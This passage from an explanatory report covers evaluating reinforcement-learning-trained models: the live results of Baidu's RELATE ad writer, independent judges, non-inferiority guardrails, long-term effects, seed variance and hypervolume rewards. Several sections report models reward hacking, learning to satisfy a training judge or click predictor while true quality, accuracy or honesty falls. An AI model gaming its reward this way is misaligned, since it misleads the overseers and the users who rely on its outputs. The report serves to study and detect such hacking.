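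Adding a model to a set never lowers the set's hypervolume, and a model that scores well by chance can raise it. Comparisons are therefore fair only between sets of about the same size. Developers can get more points on the front without more training runs by scoring checkpoints from a single run, as Li and colleagues did when they plotted accuracy against economy for their tool-using models.

### RELATE in live use

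Baidu compared RELATE with two earlier production models. The older one learned from past ads with high click rates. The other, which RELATE replaced, is the same Qwen3 model trained by imitation, with filters applied to its output afterwards:

| Model | Ads that pass compliance screening | Diversity | Change in conversions per view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 73.00% | 0.75 | |
| Imitation model | 82.70% | 0.72 | +5.25% |
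| RELATE | 93.98% | 0.82 | +9.19% |

The 9.19% gain is over the older model. If both percentages come from comparable tests, RELATE's gain over the model it replaced is 1.0919 / 1.0525 − 1, or about 3.7%. Wang and colleagues describe the improvement as statistically significant but give no confidence interval. Compliance improved more, with the share of ads that failed screening falling from 17.3% to 6.0%.

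People also compared 300 pairs of ads without knowing which model had written each one. They preferred RELATE's ad in 49% of pairs, preferred the imitation model's in 9% and saw no difference in 42%. They judged whether the text made sense and read naturally, not whether its claims matched what the advertiser offers. For example, a rater could find RELATE's published title for a search about hair loss, which translates as "Science-Based Treatment Brings Hope", correct and natural regardless of what the advertiser sells.

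The live results are good evidence that RELATE improved on its predecessors in conversions, compliance and general quality. They provide much less evidence about how conversions trade off against quality, for three reasons.

The conversion figures in the table of five versions come from the same predictor that supplied the reward. Version 2 trained on that predictor with little constraint, so its 0.450% probably partly reflects the predictor's errors. The fall in semantic quality from version 1 to version 2 is more trustworthy, because neither version trained on the semantic score. The later recovery to 0.939 is less trustworthy, because the score was by then part of the reward.

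The diversity score uses the same formula as the diversity penalty, as Wang and colleagues state. A model can raise the score by avoiding the marked phrases while making the same point in slightly different words every time.

Baidu also reports no live test of version 2. Version 2's ads might have brought in far more sales than RELATE's, or their poorer relevance might have put buyers off and erased the predicted gain. Without that test, nobody can say how many real conversions, if any, Baidu gave up for the higher quality.

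### Judges that took no part in training

The simplest way to avoid the problem with RELATE's predictor is to score the finished model with a judge that wasn't used to train it. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026) argues that the training judge's score is bound to rise, so it can't show whether the model improved or merely learned the judge's quirks. The paper therefore grades the answers again with two judges from other model families. Lee and colleagues at Meta used a second ranker on their ad texts for the same reason.

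*SeekJudge* (2026) shows how far the two kinds of score can differ. The researchers trained an 8-billion-parameter model to operate a computer, with a reward model deciding whether each attempt had succeeded. A set of fixed rules from OSWorld, a standard test of such skills, checked every attempt independently. They repeated the training with three reward models, including their own, SeekJudge. Over 75 training steps, the pass rates rose by:

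| Reward model | Rise according to the reward model | Rise according to the rules |
|---|---|---|
| CUAJudge | 30.1 points | 5.1 points |
| SeekJudge | 13.7 points | 9.5 points |
| OS-Themis | 7.9 points | 4.9 points |

The run with CUAJudge was easily the best when scored by its own reward model. When scored by the rules, it was about as good as the run with OS-Themis and clearly worse than the run with SeekJudge.

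OS-Themis's pass rate was 16.9 points lower than the rules' at the start of training and 13.9 points lower at the end. The warning sign of reward hacking is a gap that widens during training, not the gap itself. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) explains that a judge's fixed bias shifts its whole curve by a constant, so the bias cannot make one judge's score rise while another's falls. The paper checks for a widening gap by grading the model with both judges every 20 steps.

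Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, followed this gap criterion by criterion. At the data company Scale AI, they trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, with a rubric for each question. One set of runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and another used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. Three leading models from different companies served as a reference panel. The researchers then measured:

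exploitation rate = (newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejects) / (all newly credited criteria)

The rate covers only newly credited criteria, which the training judge counts as met now but did not 25 steps earlier. Criteria with more weight in the rubric count for more. With the weak judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science, so by the end most of the newly credited improvement was not visible to any of the three panel members. With the strong judge, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and did not climb.

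Results on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, support the panel's. The model trained with the weak judge scored highest at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the model trained with the strong judge was still improving at the end of training.

A new judge can still miss a loss of quality if it uses the same rubric as the training judge. One model was trained with the strong judge and tested on medical questions. When the three panel models graded against the rubric, they preferred its answers to the original model's on 85.8% of prompts. When they compared the answers without the rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4% of prompts. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness, 1.10 for relevance and 2.91 for conciseness.

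The rubrics are the likely cause. About 90% of their weight rewarded an answer for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and under 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this evidence is correlational, because they did not retrain with different rubrics. An ad rubric with ten criteria for appeal and one for truth would probably have the same weakness, and a developer who tested the trained model with that rubric would miss the problem.

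Running a panel of three leading models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the researchers found a cheaper signal that needs no outside judge. They show the trained model the rubric, collect its answers, and measure how likely the model would have been to write them without seeing the rubric. This likelihood rises as the model learns to do unprompted what the rubric requires. Within each run, it correlated with the panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and peaked within 100 steps of the panel's peak. The weak judge's score was still at or near its highest at the end of training, so it gave no indication of when to stop.

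The panel agreed with medical and science experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. But it is also made of language models and can miss the same flaws as the training judge, which is a reason to have people do some of the grading. Every month, Baidu has people grade a random sample of the ads it has shown, according to Wei and colleagues, who use the same system for the ad writer Interactor. Monthly grading would also reveal a slow decline in quality that a single test before launch would miss.

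### A limit on quality loss, set before the test

An independent judge shows whether quality fell on a set of test prompts. An A/B test can show whether it fell in use, but only if the developer measures quality during the test. Meta's test of AdLlama measured clicks but not text quality. A developer who does measure quality should decide before the test how large a loss is acceptable, because a limit chosen afterwards can be adjusted to fit the result.

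*Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes how the music service Spotify decides whether to release a change. Success metrics are meant to improve, while guardrail metrics must not get worse by more than a preset amount, the non-inferiority margin. Spotify recommends releasing a change if at least one success metric clearly improves, every guardrail stays within its margin, no metric clearly gets worse and the experiment passes its validity checks. For a model that writes ads, conversions could be the success metric and accuracy a guardrail.

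The guardrail test reverses the usual burden of proof. An ordinary test assumes that nothing has changed and looks for evidence of a difference. A non-inferiority test assumes that accuracy has fallen by the full margin and requires evidence that it hasn't:

accept the change only if (measured change in accuracy) − 1.645 · (standard error) > −margin

The 1.645 allows a 5% risk of accepting a change that lowers accuracy by exactly the margin. Suppose the current ad writer is accurate 95% of the time and the margin is one percentage point. If raters check 400 ads from each version, the standard error of the difference is about 1.5 points. Even if the two versions score the same, the test can rule out only losses larger than about 2.5 points, so the change fails the test. For an 80% chance of passing when true accuracy hasn't changed, raters would need to check about 5,900 ads from each version.

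Adding guardrails further increases the number of ads needed. With five independent guardrails, each with an 80% chance of passing a harmless change, the chance that all five pass is only 33%. Schultzberg and colleagues therefore reduce each guardrail's risk of rejecting a harmless change. To keep the overall chance at 80%, each of the five needs about a 96% chance, and the accuracy check then takes about 11,000 ads per version. The 5% risk of accepting a harmful change needs no correction, because every guardrail has to pass, including the one the change harms. If success on any one of five success metrics is enough for a release, however, each metric needs a stricter threshold, such as 1%, so that a lucky result on one is less likely to lead to a release.

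Developers who need samples this large are tempted to take a shortcut, which is to treat a change as harmless if the confidence interval for its effect includes zero. *Neutral Is Not Free* (Alcain, Kang and colleagues, 2026), from Meta, reports that most experimentation platforms use this rule. A change passes most easily when there is very little data, because the interval is then so wide that it nearly always includes zero. With abundant data, the rule can block a change whose harm is real but trivial.

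They suggest estimating the average loss that the developer should expect, counting any gain as zero:

expected loss = s · φ(m/s) − m · Φ(−m/s)

Here m is the measured change, s is its standard error, φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of a point. If accuracy appears to have fallen by 0.2 points, with a true rate of about 95%, the formula gives:

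| Ads checked per version | Standard error | Chance that accuracy fell | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 1.54 points | 55% | 0.72 points |
| 10,000 | 0.31 points | 74% | 0.25 points |

Both intervals include zero, so a developer using the shortcut would approve both changes. The change with the larger test would look riskier if judged by the chance that accuracy fell. Expected loss correctly ranks the change with the smaller test as riskier, because that test leaves room for a much larger drop. A developer who set the limit at 0.5 points would have to check more ads before releasing the change that was tested on only 400.

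Alcain and colleagues compared their rule with an expert committee's past decisions to approve 14 experiments and block three. With a limit of one per cent, the rule matched all 17 decisions, but they had used the same decisions to choose the limit. When they left out each experiment in turn, the rule still matched all the approvals and two of the three blocks. A simple threshold on the chance of harm did equally well, because the experiments all had similar standard errors. The argument for expected loss is therefore mainly mathematical.

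Like a floor on quality in training, a limit of this kind applies only to the average, so high-risk categories need their own guardrails.

### Effects that take months to appear

A misleading ad can raise sales this week and lower them next year, once customers have learned to distrust the advertiser or the platform. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarises a workshop on this problem with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most experiments last between three days and three months, but companies care about results over a quarter or a year.

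In general, the participants found this less of a problem than one might fear. Short-run and long-run effects usually have the same sign. At Netflix, a review of 200 tests found that the decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. But the participants named three kinds of change for which reversals are more common, and one is changes to signals of content quality:

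- Facebook removed several quality terms, including those against clickbait, from the ranking formula for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active by most measures. After two years they were less active.
- YouTube lowered the ranking of videos that it classified as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than in a comparison group.
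- Bing deliberately made its search results less relevant. Users at first put more effort into refining their searches, then gradually came back less often.

The participants thought that published work overstates how common reversals are, because surprising results are more interesting to report. But training a model on clicks changes content quality, so the reassuring Netflix figure may not apply. Evidence from Facebook suggests that the two-week tests common in this field could miss the harm from clickbait entirely, or even record it as a benefit.

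The design of a test can also hide long-run effects. Baidu's test of Interactor randomly chose a version for each page of search results, so one person could see ads from both versions. This is an efficient way to compare clicks, but it cannot show whether people who see only the new ads come to trust them less. Measuring that would require assigning each person to one version and keeping them on it.

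When a long test isn't possible, companies use a short-term measure that predicted long-term results in past experiments. Sigerson and colleagues report that a simple measure, such as the same metric measured early, is often hard to beat. One participant warned that such a measure can stop predicting long-term results once teams try to raise it. For example, if people who are active after seven days tend to be active after 60, a team could send everyone a notification every seven days. The seven-day figure would rise, but it would no longer predict the 60-day figure. The participants recommended running at least a few long experiments, if only to check that the short-term measure still works.

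### Repeating the training

Two training runs with identical data and settings can produce different models, because training involves random choices, such as which outputs the model samples. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model three times, changing only the seed, the number that determines those choices. Accuracy varied by 7.7 points between the runs, a larger difference than any tested change to the data or method had produced. The model reasoned in Greek, as intended, in every run and at about the same length, but the share of answers that lacked the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Performance and quality signals may therefore differ in how much they vary between runs, so a developer has to measure the variation for each.

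If a score varies between runs with a standard deviation of σ, the number of runs of each version needed to detect a true gain of δ is roughly:

n = 15.7 · σ² / δ²

If the standard deviation between runs is 5 points, an 80% chance of detecting a five-point gain at the usual 5% significance threshold requires 16 runs of each version. A three-point gain requires 44 and a two-point gain 99. With a standard deviation of 1 point, four runs of each version would be enough to detect a two-point gain.

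Few researchers can afford dozens of runs, but even three are informative. *PRIOR* (2026) compared two sets of fine-tuning examples as preparation for GRPO, training a 7-billion-parameter model on each with three seeds. Average accuracy was 69.58% for one set (standard deviation 0.19 points) and 67.47% for the other (standard deviation 1.08 points), and the first set gave higher accuracy with every seed. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, but the gap is about three times its standard error.

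The table of RELATE's five versions gives a single figure for each score and no measure of variation between runs. The change from version 1 to version 2 is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it. The improvement from version 4 to RELATE, from 0.184% to 0.203% on predicted conversions and from 0.935 to 0.939 on semantic quality, could easily be due to chance. Mahmoud and colleagues similarly acknowledge that their confidence intervals cover the choice of test prompts but not the randomness of training, because they had the resources for only one run of each kind.

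Small test sets add noise. *What Broke & Why* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed and repaired training runs, describes a ranking of models on 36 test questions that changed when the test grew to 500. It also describes a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

### When hypervolume becomes the reward

Hypervolume measures a set of models or outputs, and researchers have recently begun to train on it directly. In *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (October 2026), Takeshita, Uebayashi and colleagues at Hitachi used it to train models that write code describing electronic circuits. A good circuit uses little power, responds quickly and takes up little area, but these aims often conflict, so a designer may want several circuits with different trade-offs to choose from.

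Standard design tools estimate the power, delay and area of each circuit, and the score on each is the reference design's value divided by the new circuit's. A score of 1 equals the reference, and a score of 2 for power means half the consumption. The model sees the specification and the circuits written for it so far, with their measurements, and writes another. The reward is:

- 0 if the circuit fails its tests
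- 1 + hypervolume gain if it passes, with the gain capped at 3

The hypervolume gain is the amount by which a new circuit increases the hypervolume of the set of circuits already written. For example, suppose circuits are scored only on power and area, and the set contains one circuit with scores of (1, 1). A copy of that circuit or a worse one gains nothing. A circuit with (1.2, 0.9) gains 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, because it extends the front toward lower power. A circuit with (1.1, 1.1) is better on both and gains 1.21 − 1 = 0.21.

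For comparison, Takeshita and colleagues trained models in the same step-by-step way on two simpler rewards. One depended only on passing the tests, and the other added the product of the three scores. Under either, a copy of an earlier successful circuit gets the same reward as the original, and copying is less risky than trying something new. The models learned to copy and often produced only one distinct circuit in a whole sequence.

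The researchers also tested the models before this training, and versions trained with the product reward but without seeing earlier circuits. The table gives the hypervolume after ten circuits, as a share of the hypervolume of the best circuits found by all the methods together:

| Training | 3-billion-parameter model | 7-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.1% | 38.4% |
| Tests and product, without earlier circuits | 18.0% | 37.8% |
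| Tests only, with earlier circuits | 19.2% | 33.5% |
| Tests and product, with earlier circuits | 21.6% | 32.0% |
| Tests and hypervolume gain, with earlier circuits | 32.4% | 43.2% |

Hypervolume gain performed best as a reward with both models. The 95% confidence intervals for its lead over the untrained models run from 2.1 to 24.8 points for the smaller model and from 0.6 to 9.0 for the larger, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The test covered 45 problems, and the intervals don't account for variation between training runs. Avoiding copies explains only part of the improvement, because a simpler reward with a penalty for repetition produced far fewer duplicates but still did worse.

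The lead also shrank when the researchers pooled circuits from many sequences. With 30 sequences, the 7-billion-parameter model without hypervolume training caught up. The training therefore seems to have helped the model find good circuits sooner, which is valuable when each takes minutes or hours to evaluate. It did not clearly extend the range of circuits the model could find.

Hypervolume is a weaker measure of success when it is also the reward, because the models were trained to raise nearly the same quantity that the table reports. RELATE had the same problem with its diversity score. The problem is smaller here because the scores come from test programs and design tools, which are harder to exploit than a click predictor. ParetoPO uses hypervolume to adjust its training rewards, but Li and colleagues avoided the problem by reporting accuracy and the number of tool calls separately.

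The larger risk is that hypervolume rewards variety for its own sake. An advertiser may not want the extreme trade-offs that a circuit designer can use. Suppose a model has already written an honest kettle ad that scores 0.6 for clicks and 1.0 for accuracy. A slightly more attractive honest ad, at 0.65 and 1.0, adds 0.05 to the hypervolume measured from (0, 0). A mostly false ad that scores 0.9 for clicks and 0.3 for accuracy adds 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09, so training would favour the false one. If the developer moves the reference point to an accuracy of 0.9, the false ad adds nothing and the honest one still adds a little. The developer has to set the reference point before training, because training will push the model towards whatever extremes it allows.
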